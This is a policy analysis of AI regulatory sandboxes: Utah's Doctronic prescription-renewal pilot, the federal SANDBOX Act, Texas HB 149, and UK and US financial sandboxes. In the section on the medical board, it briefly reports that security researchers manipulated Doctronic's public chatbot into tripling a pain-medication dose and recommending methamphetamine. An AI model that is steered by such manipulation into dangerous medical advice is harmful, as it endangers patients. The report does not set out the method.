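| Limits on users and places | Listed as part of every agreement's scope limits | Listed as examples of possible scope limits |
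| Disclosures to consumers | Left to the office's rules | Every agreement must set out any that apply |
| Restitution to users | Listed among the possible terms | Not mentioned |

The change to user limits matters because the mole trial relied mainly on them as a safeguard. An agreement must still limit the scope of the test somehow, but it is no longer clear that it must limit the number of people involved.

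The old definition of regulatory mitigation began with "when restitution to users may be required". Restitution usually means returning what someone has paid or lost. Under that phrase, an agreement could have required a company to repay users or limited when it had to. Removing the phrase therefore took away no guaranteed right, and the office can still make repayment a condition under its power to set other terms. But officials no longer have a reminder to consider repayment in the list of possible terms.

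Neither version mentions a limit on damages. A company could argue that fear of lawsuits "might impede" its product, so the office can waive the law behind those lawsuits. The argument is weak because the licensing agency that signs the agreement has no authority over a private person's claim.

### What the licensing division gave up for Doctronic

Doctronic offers a chatbot that answers health questions, and video visits with its doctors for $39. On 23 and 24 October 2025, it signed a contract with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's doctors. The signed contract is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The service opened to patients in January 2026.

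A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses, and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new medicine or change a dose.

The contract relaxes the law in four ways, for these renewals only:

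- The software may authorise a renewal to a Utah pharmacist.
- The Division will not act against the company for practising without a licence.
- The Division will not enforce certain telehealth duties, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to each patient.
- The Division will not discipline a doctor or other provider whose name appears on the renewal, if that person only relied on the software and had no contact with the patient.

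The first of these is a rule waiver, and the others are mostly enforcement relief. The waiver may prevent a patient from citing the missing licence as evidence of carelessness. The relaxed record-keeping duty could also weaken a patient's case, although the company has promised to log every decision and make the logs available for review.

Only the Division gave anything up. Two clauses preserve the legal remedies of users, third parties and every part of the state government except the Division. Suppose the software renews a blood-pressure medicine that no longer suits a patient, and the patient faints while driving and hits a cyclist. Both keep whatever claims they would have had without the agreement.

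Federal law also still applies. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that both federal and state law restrict prescribing, but that the Food and Drug Administration had signalled it did not plan to intervene. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), a fuller version of the same story, Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. The pilot therefore depends partly on the agency choosing not to intervene, which Utah cannot promise.

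### The limits on the pilot

The software may renew only the 192 medicines on a closed list. They range from vitamin E to blood thinners, and the list excludes controlled substances. Review by doctors becomes lighter in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, doctors check every decision afterwards.
- From then on, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month.

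The agreement sets no maximum number of patients. The phases can also change, because the office's director can amend the protocol in writing after consulting the Division. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company samples only 10% of cases, a much looser requirement than the one in the signed text.

Every month the company must report how many requests the software accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and what users complained about. It must also tell the office about any harm to a patient it learns of. If the company misses an obligation, the office can ask for a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement becomes void if the company cannot produce an adequate one. This works rather like a cure period, though the office can also terminate the agreement without asking for a plan.

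No clause requires insurance. Doctronic must have adequate "financial resources", but the contract names no sum. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Doctronic says it has the first malpractice policy for AI. If so, patients are better protected than the contract requires, but the state has set no minimum cover, and Doctronic could drop the policy without breaching any express term.

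### A $200 cap in the company's own terms

The state had preserved patients' claims, but Doctronic tried to restrict them in its terms of service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, identifies a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same section capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals under the pilot from the cap.

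A court might have refused to enforce these terms against a badly injured patient, and they would not have bound the cyclist, who never accepted them. Still, the pilot had been running for about four months when the office proposed the change. The office's later slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, list updated terms "to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements. To preserve liability, a sandbox agreement needs a clause forbidding participants from limiting it by contract, and the Doctronic agreement had none.

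Even with the terms corrected, it is unclear what a patient could claim. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, criticised the contract as murky on this point in a commentary described in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Courts have not decided whether a company whose software signs has the same responsibility, mostly because no one has brought them such a case. The agreement preserves every "legally available remedy" without creating any new ones.

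### The medical board asks for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service had opened. In a letter of 20 April, it strongly recommended that the state suspend the programme immediately. The board argued that every refill needs a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

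Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that about a month earlier, security researchers had tricked the company's public chatbot into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. The Utah service, however, has some separate safeguards.

The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. It also objected that the 11 of 14 board members who signed the letter had acted outside a public meeting.

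Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, backed the board in May. On 21 May the board voted unanimously, this time in a public meeting, to ratify the letter and to hold a joint meeting with the AI office, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The two bodies have since set up a working group.

The state's answer was good for the first phase, but the board was worried about software renewing prescriptions without a doctor, which is the purpose of the later phases. The office partly conceded this in its May memorandum. It accepted that missing information does the most damage in the care of chronic illness, which is what the pilot covers. It proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and screening patients for signs of bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners.

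The office preferred to have Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records, and note the reasons of those who decline, rather than require the company to obtain each patient's full record. It argued that many ordinary refills go through without a full record, and that a strict requirement could shut out people with no regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22.1% of Utah adults.

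### What the first results can show

After about three months, the office said on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incident to it. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because the plan left most measurement of them to later phases.

The five-month results came out in May. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases, Fierce Healthcare reports. The software passed the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

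These figures are encouraging, but they come from Doctronic's own doctors, and the office has commissioned an independent review. The remaining 3% matters more once the software acts alone, because if the rate held, about 30 of every 1,000 recommended renewals would go to a pharmacy even though two doctors would not have been satisfied with the information. A random 10% check would catch about three of them, probably after the patient had collected the medicine.

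A trial of this size also provides little evidence about rare harms. If none of 250 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. This estimate uses a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of patients. With 1,250 patients, the figure falls to 0.24%. A doctor checked every renewal for the first 250 patients, so their safety is poor evidence about how safe the software is on its own.

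The programme has grown anyway. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's, and the office has asked the medical board to help it evaluate about 40 more proposals. Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, so it needs an extension to keep its protection.

### ElizaChat's thirty days

Utah's first agreement waived much less. ElizaChat was developing an app for schools to offer teenagers, to help them manage emotions and relationships. The company did not intend to provide therapy, but conversations could drift into therapy, which requires a licence. The agreement, which TechBuzz News (2024) reported in December 2024, gives the company 30 days to correct such lapses. Consumer protection law still applies, and the company must refer severe cases to trusted adults.

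Suppose a student describes panic attacks and the app replies with a course of treatment. The company finds the conversation, connects the student with a licensed therapist, changes the app within 30 days and pays no penalty. The cure period works well here because the breach was an accident that the company could find and correct. A cure period would not have helped Doctronic, because its software, like the mole app, needs a waiver to operate.

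The 30-day cure period would also do little for a suicidal student who got dangerous advice from the app. That student needs help within minutes, which the agreement provides for through the duty to involve an adult. The cure period protects the company from a penalty while it improves the app for later students.

### A model that could aid a large cyberattack

Suppose a developer has a frontier model that can find and exploit software flaws better than most human experts. The developer wants 200 Utah companies to use the model for a year to test their defences. The same model could help an attacker shut down hospitals and payment systems in a dozen states, at a cost of $20 billion.

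The developer would probably pass the first test, on technical expertise, because few organisations know more about such models. However, the intrusion into Hugging Face showed that expertise does not guarantee control.

The third test, on benefits, is also easy to pass. Better cyber defence is a potential benefit to consumers, and the statute requires only that the benefits "may outweigh" the identified risks. Those risks are the ones that come from "mitigated enforcement of regulations", not from the product as a whole. If Utah waived a minor disclosure rule for the model, the added risk might be close to zero, and the developer could pass even if the model was extremely dangerous for other reasons.

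The second, financial test depends on what "obligations during testing" means. A large developer can easily pay for staff, audits and monthly reports. But if the obligations include compensation for the worst plausible accident, which is $20 billion in this example, a company with $5 billion in assets would be $15 billion short. The statute doesn't set an amount or require insurance, so the office could decide that the obligations exclude this compensation.

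The fourth test is harder to meet. While the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can watch how customers use it and cut them off. A plan can reduce the chance that someone steals a copy, but the developer can't monitor a stolen copy or cut off its users. The test also covers only "identified" risks, and a new model may have abilities that nobody has discovered yet.

The developer could not meet the fifth test on any reasonable reading, because a cap of 200 customers would not limit how many people the model could harm. The developer could reduce the risk by testing the model only on isolated computers, but it would then have little need for customers or a Utah agreement.

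The office decides whether a company has met these tests, and words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient" give it considerable discretion. The statute does not exclude any kind of AI or any level of possible harm. The office may consult people who could evaluate a frontier model, but the statute does not require it to.

It is also unclear what Utah would waive. Doctronic needed relief from licensing rules, which the Division administers. But other authorities control the laws that matter most for a dangerous cyber model. Utah cannot suspend the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, excuse a developer from California's reporting duties, or take away an Ohio hospital's legal claims. The proposed federal programme is aimed at federal rules, but no Utah agency can waive those rules on the federal government's behalf.

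Utah could waive more if it passed its own law on frontier models. KSL's *The trust factor* describes HB 286, a bill lawmakers considered in 2026 that would require developers of these models to publish child protection plans and would set penalties of up to $3 million. The sandbox statute refers to any "law or rule" that might impede a product, with no exception for laws of this kind. Unless the legislature added an exception, the office and the responsible agency could reduce those penalties for a participant.

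Suppose they did, and also gave the developer the 30 days ElizaChat has to cure a breach. On the first day, a thief uses a customer's account to break into a hospital network and destroy its records and backups. On the third day, two patients die because doctors cannot see their allergy records. By the twentieth day, the developer has found and closed the gap in its safeguards. The state cannot penalise it because it cured the breach within 30 days, even though closing the gap did not undo the deaths or restore the records.

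The families could still sue, and the office could still end the test. But the developer would have known from the start that it would pay no penalty for a first failure if it made repairs quickly, which weakens its reason to find the gap beforehand. Utah could avoid this without changing its statute by writing agreements whose cure period covers late reports and other correctable lapses but ends once a breach causes serious harm.

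## How much further do the Texas sandbox and the proposed federal waiver go?

Utah can relax only its own law. The *SANDBOX Act* (S. 2750), which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced in September 2025, would let companies set aside federal rules for up to ten years, in some cases over the objection of the agency that enforces them. Congress has not passed it. Texas's own sandbox law, in effect since 1 January 2026, allows waivers of state statutes as well as regulations.

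### Which federal rules could a company set aside?

The bill covers nearly every rule that a federal agency makes, whether or not Congress ordered the agency to write it, along with guidance, bulletins and lists of frequently asked questions. To apply, a company needs a product or service that uses AI, or a "business model or production method" that does so at least in part, so a factory with AI somewhere in its process could qualify.

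The federal waiver could not lift requirements set by Acts of Congress, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion*. This limit can decide whether a waiver is worth having. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, describes two changes that business groups have asked for. The Chamber of Commerce wants to relax lenders' duty to explain why they refused credit, which is difficult to meet when a lender's model is hard to interpret. A waiver could lift the regulator's version of that duty, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself entitles applicants to specific reasons. Business Roundtable wants the Federal Reserve to exclude generative AI from its 2011 guidance on banks' quantitative models. A waiver could remove that requirement entirely because it is only guidance.

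The federal government has few rules on frontier models to waive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. If Congress later ordered an agency to write safety rules for these models, the SANDBOX Act would make those rules waivable too, unless the new law exempted them. For now, the federal rules that protect against mass deaths from AI are mostly older ones for dangerous industries.

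Suppose a chemical company wants AI to run the valves on its chlorine tanks. An Environmental Protection Agency rule on accidental releases requires the plant to review changes to its procedures before making them. The software adjusts procedures every hour, so the company asks for a waiver of the review. It could apply for one even though Congress ordered the agency in 1990 to write rules of this kind. The company would still have a general duty under the Clean Air Act to run a safe plant.

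### What happens if the agency says nothing, or says no?

The company would apply to the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. The Director would have 14 days to pass the application to the responsible agency. The agency would then have 90 days, extendable once by 30 days, to weigh the benefits against the risks and give a written decision. If the agency missed the deadline, the Director would have to presume that it did not object and could go ahead.

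Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block* calls this an automatic grant. That slightly overstates it, because no waiver takes effect until the company, the Director and the head of the agency have entered into a written agreement. But the agreement may not make up for the agency's silence. It must set out how the company will mitigate the risks described in the agency's written decision, and an agency that missed the deadline has not described any. The Director could still add safeguards, but the bill does not require it.

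An agency has to do more work to refuse a waiver than to stay silent. It must explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm is, and why it could not approve part of the application or change it. The company can then appeal to the Director, who decides within 60 days whether the company has "sufficiently" addressed the agency's concerns. In the chlorine plant example, the Director's advisory office, which has no plant inspectors, could overrule the agency that does.

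The Director can also apply for a waiver without waiting for a company to ask. Kraus points out that if the agency refuses, the Director decides the appeal. Once the waiver exists, any company can apply to use it.

### Ten years, and no general power to stop

A waiver lasts two years, and a company can ask for four two-year renewals. The Director must grant a renewal unless the facts have materially changed or the company is violating its agreement and cannot fix the violation.

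While a waiver is in force, the bill lets the Director revoke it only for a breach of the agreement, and the company first gets at least 30 days to correct the breach. If the chlorine plant keeps to its agreement but the software turns out to be more dangerous than expected, nothing in the bill lets the Director end the waiver early. The agency could insist on a stop clause when it negotiates the agreement, and it would keep its powers under other laws. Still, the bill gives the Director less power to end a waiver than Utah's law gives its AI office, which can end an agreement at any time for any reason.

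Under the federal waiver, a company faces neither civil nor criminal enforcement of the waived rule while it keeps to its agreement, whereas the EU's exemption covers only administrative fines. A company that breaches the agreement appears to lose this protection immediately, even though it has 30 days to save the waiver. ElizaChat's cure period in Utah was more generous.

The bill also aims to change rules permanently. Each year the Director would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend because companies had operated safely without them, and Congress could act on the list through a fast procedure that requires only simple majorities in both houses. A record of safe operation is reasonable evidence about a paperwork rule but poor evidence about rare disasters. If five chlorine plants ran for ten years without the review and had no major release, the accident rate could still be as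 high as 6% per plant per year, by the rule of thumb used for Utah's prescription pilot.

### What do the consumer clauses leave out?

Suppose that in the third month the software opens the wrong valve. A chlorine cloud kills 60 people who live nearby and closes a port for two weeks. Businesses that suffered no physical damage lose $3 billion in trade. None of the dead were customers of the plant, which sells its chlorine to water utilities.

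The bill's main protection for injured people forbids waiving or modifying a consumer's existing right to sue for "actual damages or an equitable remedy". Actual damages compensate for a loss, and an equitable remedy is usually a court order to do or stop something. The bill does not define "consumer", but the word does not naturally cover someone who lives next to a factory.

The neighbours could still sue. The Director can waive only federal agency rules, and their claims would rest mainly on state negligence law. The bill also states that it does not affect any law outside the waiver. It never mentions the neighbours' right to sue, but nothing in it takes that right away.

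A right that survives this way is easier to attack. The company could argue that Congress expressly protected only consumers because it was willing to let a waiver block other people's claims. It might also cite *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag because federal rules had deliberately left manufacturers a choice. The Court did so even though the statute expressly preserved common-law liability. The neighbours could answer that the bill requires participants to tell consumers that they are "not immune from existing civil liability for any loss or damage". This is only a notice, but it is good evidence that Congress did not mean a waiver to block ordinary lawsuits. The neighbours would probably win this point, but they could no longer argue that the plant broke a safety rule by skipping the review.

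Punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, go beyond actual damages, so the clause does not preserve them even for consumers. Punitive damages under state law would probably survive too, because no federal rule creates them.

The omission could deprive people of claims that depend directly on a federal rule. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, people who receive repeated sales calls in breach of the federal do-not-call rules can claim up to $500 per call, even if the calls cost them nothing. If a company obtained a waiver of those rules for an AI that makes sales calls, the AI's calls would no longer breach them. The clause would still allow people to claim for actual loss, but the loss from an unwanted call is close to zero. Kraus writes that the programme could not modify consumers' private rights of action, but the text protects only some of what consumers can sue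 for.

American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses, such as the lost trade, with or without a sandbox. After a gas storage well leaked for months near Los Angeles, the California Supreme Court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover lost income from the gas company. For losses like these, the public enforcement that the waiver lifts may be the only legal pressure on the plant.

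| Claim | Does the bill expressly preserve it? | Could a waiver remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Injured consumer's actual damages | Yes | No |
| Injured consumer's punitive damages under state law | No | Probably not |
| Neighbour's negligence claim under state law | No | Probably not, but the broken-rule argument may go |
| Fixed sums for breach of a waived federal rule | No | Probably |
| Lost trade without physical damage | No | Often there is no claim to remove |

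The bill treats bystanders inconsistently. When an agency reviews an application, "health and safety risk" means a risk of harm to any human, so the agency should consider the plant's neighbours. But "risk of economic damage" covers only tangible, physical harm to "the property or assets of a consumer", which excludes a drained bank account, a neighbour's ruined car and a closed port.

The duty to report incidents within 72 hours is narrower still. It covers harm to a consumer's health and safety, economic damage (presumably in the same limited sense), and unfair or deceptive trade practices, so a chlorine leak that killed sixty neighbours would not trigger it. Participants must also describe any adverse incident in periodic reports, but in a two-year waiver these are due after 40 days, after about 13 months and a month before the end. The government would surely learn of a chlorine leak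 much sooner through other laws. But if an AI agent corrupted a stranger's files in the third month, the Director might not hear of it for ten months. An agreement could require faster reports, and changing "a consumer" to "any person" in the bill would close most of the gap.

### Outdated rules or a Trojan horse?

Supporters argue that many federal rules make little sense for AI and keep useful products off the market. Kraus says, for example, that transport rules that assume a human operator could hold back driverless cars, drones and ships. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, the senator said the sandbox is "NOT a free pass", because courts already apply negligence, contract and consumer protection law to AI. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, compares the programme to clinical trials that test regulations instead of medicines.

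Cruz is largely right about negligence. But the senator also said that conduct "illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI", which is hard to reconcile with the bill. A chlorine plant run by software could get permission to skip the review of changes that a plant run by people would have to carry out. The comparison with clinical trials is also imperfect, because patients agree to take part and researchers can stop the trial if the drug proves dangerous. The plant's neighbours never agreed, and the bill has no equivalent power to stop.

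Rules written for vehicles with human drivers do cause problems, but fixing them doesn't require a waiver this broad. Federal law has long let the road safety regulator exempt vehicles from its standards, generally no more than 2,500 a year per manufacturer. The SANDBOX Act provides for testing "on a limited basis" but sets no numerical limit.

Some supporters like the features that worry critics. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, the Abundance Institute praises the bill because it "flips the burden onto regulators", and Meta welcomes its broad scope.

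In September 2026, Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner attacked that breadth in the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*. They argue that the bill uses innovation as cover for an unprecedented mechanism of broad federal deregulation. The bill's definitions give this argument considerable support, since an applicant needs only some use of AI to ask for relief from almost any agency's rules. But the word "unfettered" in the paper's full title is an overstatement, because the programme cannot waive statutes or state law.

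The criticism comes from free-market advocates as well as the left. *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (National Taxpayers Union Foundation, 2025), from a free-market group that favours sandboxes, objects that the waivers are too broad and last too long and that the bill concentrates authority in the White House. A coalition letter published by the screenwriters' union (WGA, 2025) argues that no pilot could need a decade.

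The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. The American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *SANDBOX Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors and no later action. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and a senator would then have to reintroduce it. The idea has spread to the CLARITY Act, a bill on digital assets, which includes a similar waiver for financial rules called "AI Innovation Labs". Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026) describes a letter opposing that waiver.

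### Texas can waive statutes

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) created a sandbox under the state's Department of Information Resources. The sandbox chapter of the state's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) lets a company test an AI system for up to 36 months without a licence or registration it would otherwise need. The department can extend a test for "good cause", and the statute doesn't limit the length or number of extensions, so a Texas test could in principle outlast a federal one.

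In Texas, both the department and any agency that would normally regulate the company must approve the test, and silence does not count as approval. But the state can waive a "law or regulation", while the federal bill would allow waivers only of agency rules.

The attorney general may not "file or pursue charges" for violations of a waived law during the test, and state agencies may not impose fines or suspend licences for them. The state also cannot punish those violations after the test ends. The statute does not mention local district attorneys, who bring most criminal cases in Texas. One of them might try to prosecute, and the company would argue that the waived law did not apply to it.

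The statute also does not mention private lawsuits, so an injured person, whether a customer or a bystander, should keep any claim under ordinary Texas law, though again without the broken-rule argument. Texas has no clause that singles out consumers, so it does not suggest that other people's claims matter less, but it also does not expressly guarantee anyone's claims.

HB 149 bars waivers for one group of rules. Companies may not build or use AI with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime or to discriminate unlawfully, or with the sole intent of violating constitutional rights or producing child sexual abuse material. Government bodies may not use AI for social scoring or for certain kinds of biometric identification. Government bodies and health care providers must also tell people when they are dealing with AI.

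Most of the prohibitions on companies depend on intent, so they do little about accidents. Suppose a developer tests the cyber model from the Utah example in Texas, and a thief uses it to shut down hospitals. The developer did not intend to encourage a crime, so it has broken none of the rules that Texas does not waive. A company that does break one has 60 days after the attorney general's notice to cure the violation. If it fails to, the penalty is at most $12,000 for a violation that a court considers curable, $200,000 for one it considers uncurable, and $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

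Participants report every three months on performance, risks and feedback from people using the system. The sandbox chapter sets no deadline for reporting an accident and has no provision for feedback from outsiders. But a regulator or the state's AI council can recommend removing a company whose system poses an "undue risk to public safety or welfare", even if the company has broken no promise. The federal bill does not include this ground for removal.

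The Texas sandbox appears to have had no participants as of August 2026. Government Technology's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies* reported that month that the department had begun work with six agencies, but in a separate sandbox for public bodies. The governor and legislative leaders had not yet filled the AI council, which the department must consult when it sets up the programme for companies. According to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*, the state's incoming governor and attorney general have promised more industry regulation and consumer protection. They may make waivers harder to get, but the new attorney general could not charge a participant under a law that the state had already waived for it.

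## What did financial regulators waive in their sandboxes, and did it cause harm?

Financial regulators waived much less than Texas law allows or the SANDBOX Act proposes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, mostly gave small companies a restricted licence and explained the rules to them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went further for a few companies but has since dropped its programmes. It is harder to tell whether the trials harmed anyone, because researchers have mainly studied how much money the companies raised and how many survived, not what their customers lost.

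### The FCA's four tools

A company in the UK generally needs the FCA's authorisation before it can offer financial services. Before the sandbox, a start-up that wanted to try an idea on ten customers had to meet the same requirements as one opening a full business. The FCA's proposal for the programme, *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), described four tools for making such tests easier.

A restricted authorisation is a licence that covers only the test. The company must meet requirements in proportion to what it will do in the test, and the licence can limit the number or type of its customers. With individual guidance, the FCA explains how a rule applies to the test and will not act against a company that follows the explanation.

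A waiver lets the company do something that would otherwise break an FCA rule. The FCA can grant one only if complying would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve the rule's purpose, and the waiver would not harm the FCA's objectives, which include protecting consumers. It can waive only its own rules, not Acts of Parliament, and it could not waive EU law while the UK was an EU member.

The FCA can also write a letter promising no enforcement action. Under the 2015 proposal, it would do so only when it was reasonably satisfied that the test did not break its requirements. Such a letter reassures a company that is probably acting lawfully already, so it would not have helped the maker of the mole app, which needed a waiver. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, its current page for applicants, describes the letters more broadly, as an option when the FCA can't offer guidance or a waiver but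 thinks a promise is justified.

In either version, the promise lasts only as long as the test, covers only the FCA's own disciplinary action and does not limit the company's liability to its customers. The FCA also planned to keep the right to close a trial. It decides case by case whether to write a letter, whereas the EU AI Act exempts participants from fines if they meet its conditions.

The FCA used restricted authorisation more than any other tool in the sandbox's first year, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). It accepted 50 of the 146 applicants in the first two rounds, and 41 of those 50 went on to test. The report doesn't give the number of waivers or letters. The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) records that 41 companies had received a restricted authorisation or a change to an existing one by April 2019, when 110 tests were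 finished or under way.

Companies that expected the UK sandbox to relax the rules were disappointed. Fahy interviewed 21 financial technology companies, 15 of which had taken part, for *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* (2022), a chapter of a dissertation on the sandbox. Most agreed that the sandbox made testing cheaper, but the rules had rarely made their tests illegal. One participant said the FCA "don't tend to accept compromises" on actual rules, and several thought the sandbox was no faster or easier than the ordinary route. All the companies were small or medium-sized, so a large bank might have fared differently.

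The FCA was also strict about capital. Some start-ups wanted to underwrite their own insurance during a test, but many could not meet the initial requirements for becoming insurers. The FCA suggested that they sell policies backed by an established insurer instead. That way, a company with enough money would pay any claims.

### Who would repay the customers?

The FCA's letters and waivers do not remove customers' right to sue, but the FCA acknowledged in an appendix to its 2015 proposal that some civil claims "might be hampered". Under the Financial Services and Markets Act, a private customer can sue an authorised company for losses caused by a breach of many FCA rules. If the FCA has waived the rule, there is no breach and the customer cannot bring this claim. A UK waiver can therefore remove a whole ground for suing, though the customer can still argue negligence separately, whereas a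 waiver in Utah or Texas may remove one argument for negligence. A letter weakens the customer's claim less because the rule still applies, but the company can tell the court that the regulator saw no breach.

Customers in the UK had two other protections. The Financial Ombudsman Service decides complaints based on what is fair and reasonable, and it does not have to accept compensation terms that a company agreed with the FCA. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme pays customers of failed companies, up to fixed limits, from levies on the industry. Both covered sandbox tests of products within their remit. But after a waiver, the scheme would pay only if the company had also broken the general law, for example by being negligent.

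The scheme matters because most participants were start-ups, which often fail. Under it, a customer who won a claim against a bankrupt company could still recover some money. Utah's AI sandbox has no such scheme.

The FCA considered four ways to protect customers during a test:

- Accept only customers who had given informed consent and knew what compensation was available.
- Agree the disclosures, protection and compensation separately for each test.
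- Give customers the same rights as any other company's customers.
- Make the company repay every loss, including investment losses, and prove in advance that it could afford to.

The FCA preferred to agree terms for each test, so it set no standard sum that a company had to be able to pay. Some of the terms were demanding. Companies that used digital currencies to send money abroad often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. Another company promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or else lend the customer 95% of its market value, interest-free. The FCA made the company hold extra capital to cover these promises. It would have needed up to £1.425 million to cover five homes worth £300,000 each.

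Every company also had to plan how to end its test at any point with minimal harm to customers. By October 2017, one company had used its plan, because too few customers had signed up. That was a fairly easy case, since nobody was losing money at the time.

### Upstart and the American no-action letters

The CFPB, which enforces federal consumer finance law, gave its first no-action letter to Upstart in September 2017. Upstart runs an online lending platform whose model considers applicants' education and employment as well as their credit history. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics. A model can do this indirectly, for example by using the university someone attended to predict whether they will repay. CFPB staff said they did not currently intend to recommend enforcement against Upstart's model under the Act, and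 Upstart agreed to send the bureau information about its lending.

In 2019 the CFPB published results from Upstart's own comparison of its lending model with a conventional one. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, at average interest rates 16% lower. The following year the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared Upstart's loan offers for hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. The group compared only a few applicants, so its result could not show how the model treated Black borrowers on average.

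Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, produced better evidence when it monitored Upstart's lending under an agreement between the company and two advocacy groups. It found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than white applicants. Fair lending enforcement exists to investigate gaps like this, but it took private monitoring to reveal this one. The gap alone doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, because the two groups may differ in ways that affect repayment.

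In September 2019 the CFPB finalised a revised policy on no-action letters and a new programme called the Compliance Assistance Sandbox, according to the news site Regulatory Report. Under the sandbox, a company that followed its approval in good faith had a defence against liability under three statutes on credit and electronic payments, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Customers can also sue under those statutes, so the sandbox gave companies a form of liability relief that the FCA's letters did not.

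Payactiv, for example, lets workers draw part of their wages before payday. In December 2020 the CFPB approved its service, reasoning that these advances were not credit under the Truth in Lending Act. A worker who believed that Payactiv's fees were undisclosed interest would then have found it very hard to win damages under that Act, but could still bring claims under other laws. *An Unsafe Sandbox*, an article in the *University of Illinois Law Review*'s online edition, argues that the policy did not satisfy consumers, companies or regulators.

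Both companies gave up their protection in June 2022. Upstart, which had received a second letter in 2020, wanted to add variables to its model and asked the CFPB to end the letter so that it could do so without waiting for the bureau to review them. Payactiv wanted to change its fees, and the CFPB had also warned it about statements that wrongly implied the bureau's endorsement. A promise based on one version of a model loses value quickly if the company keeps retraining it, and developers now update AI models far more often than lenders did then.

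In May 2022, the CFPB concluded that its no-action letters and sandbox were ineffective, as quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *How Regulatory Sandbox Programs Can Promote Technological Innovation and Consumer Welfare*. It let the policies expire that September. *CFPB ending no action letter sandbox policies* (2022), from ICBA, a bankers' association that had supported the policies, reports that the bureau ended them because they had not encouraged innovation that benefits consumers and fell short on transparency and public participation.

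On 10 January 2025, ten days before the change of administration, the bureau unexpectedly issued new versions of the policies. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Reboots Policy Statements for No-Action Letters and Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) explains that these were meant to fix several perceived faults, including relief that benefited a single company and had no expiry date. The bureau's new leadership withdrew them on 12 May 2025, along with a large body of other guidance (Morgan Lewis, *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*). One reason given in the withdrawal notice (CFPB, 2025) was that the bureau would now issue guidance only where necessary and would reduce the cost of compliance.

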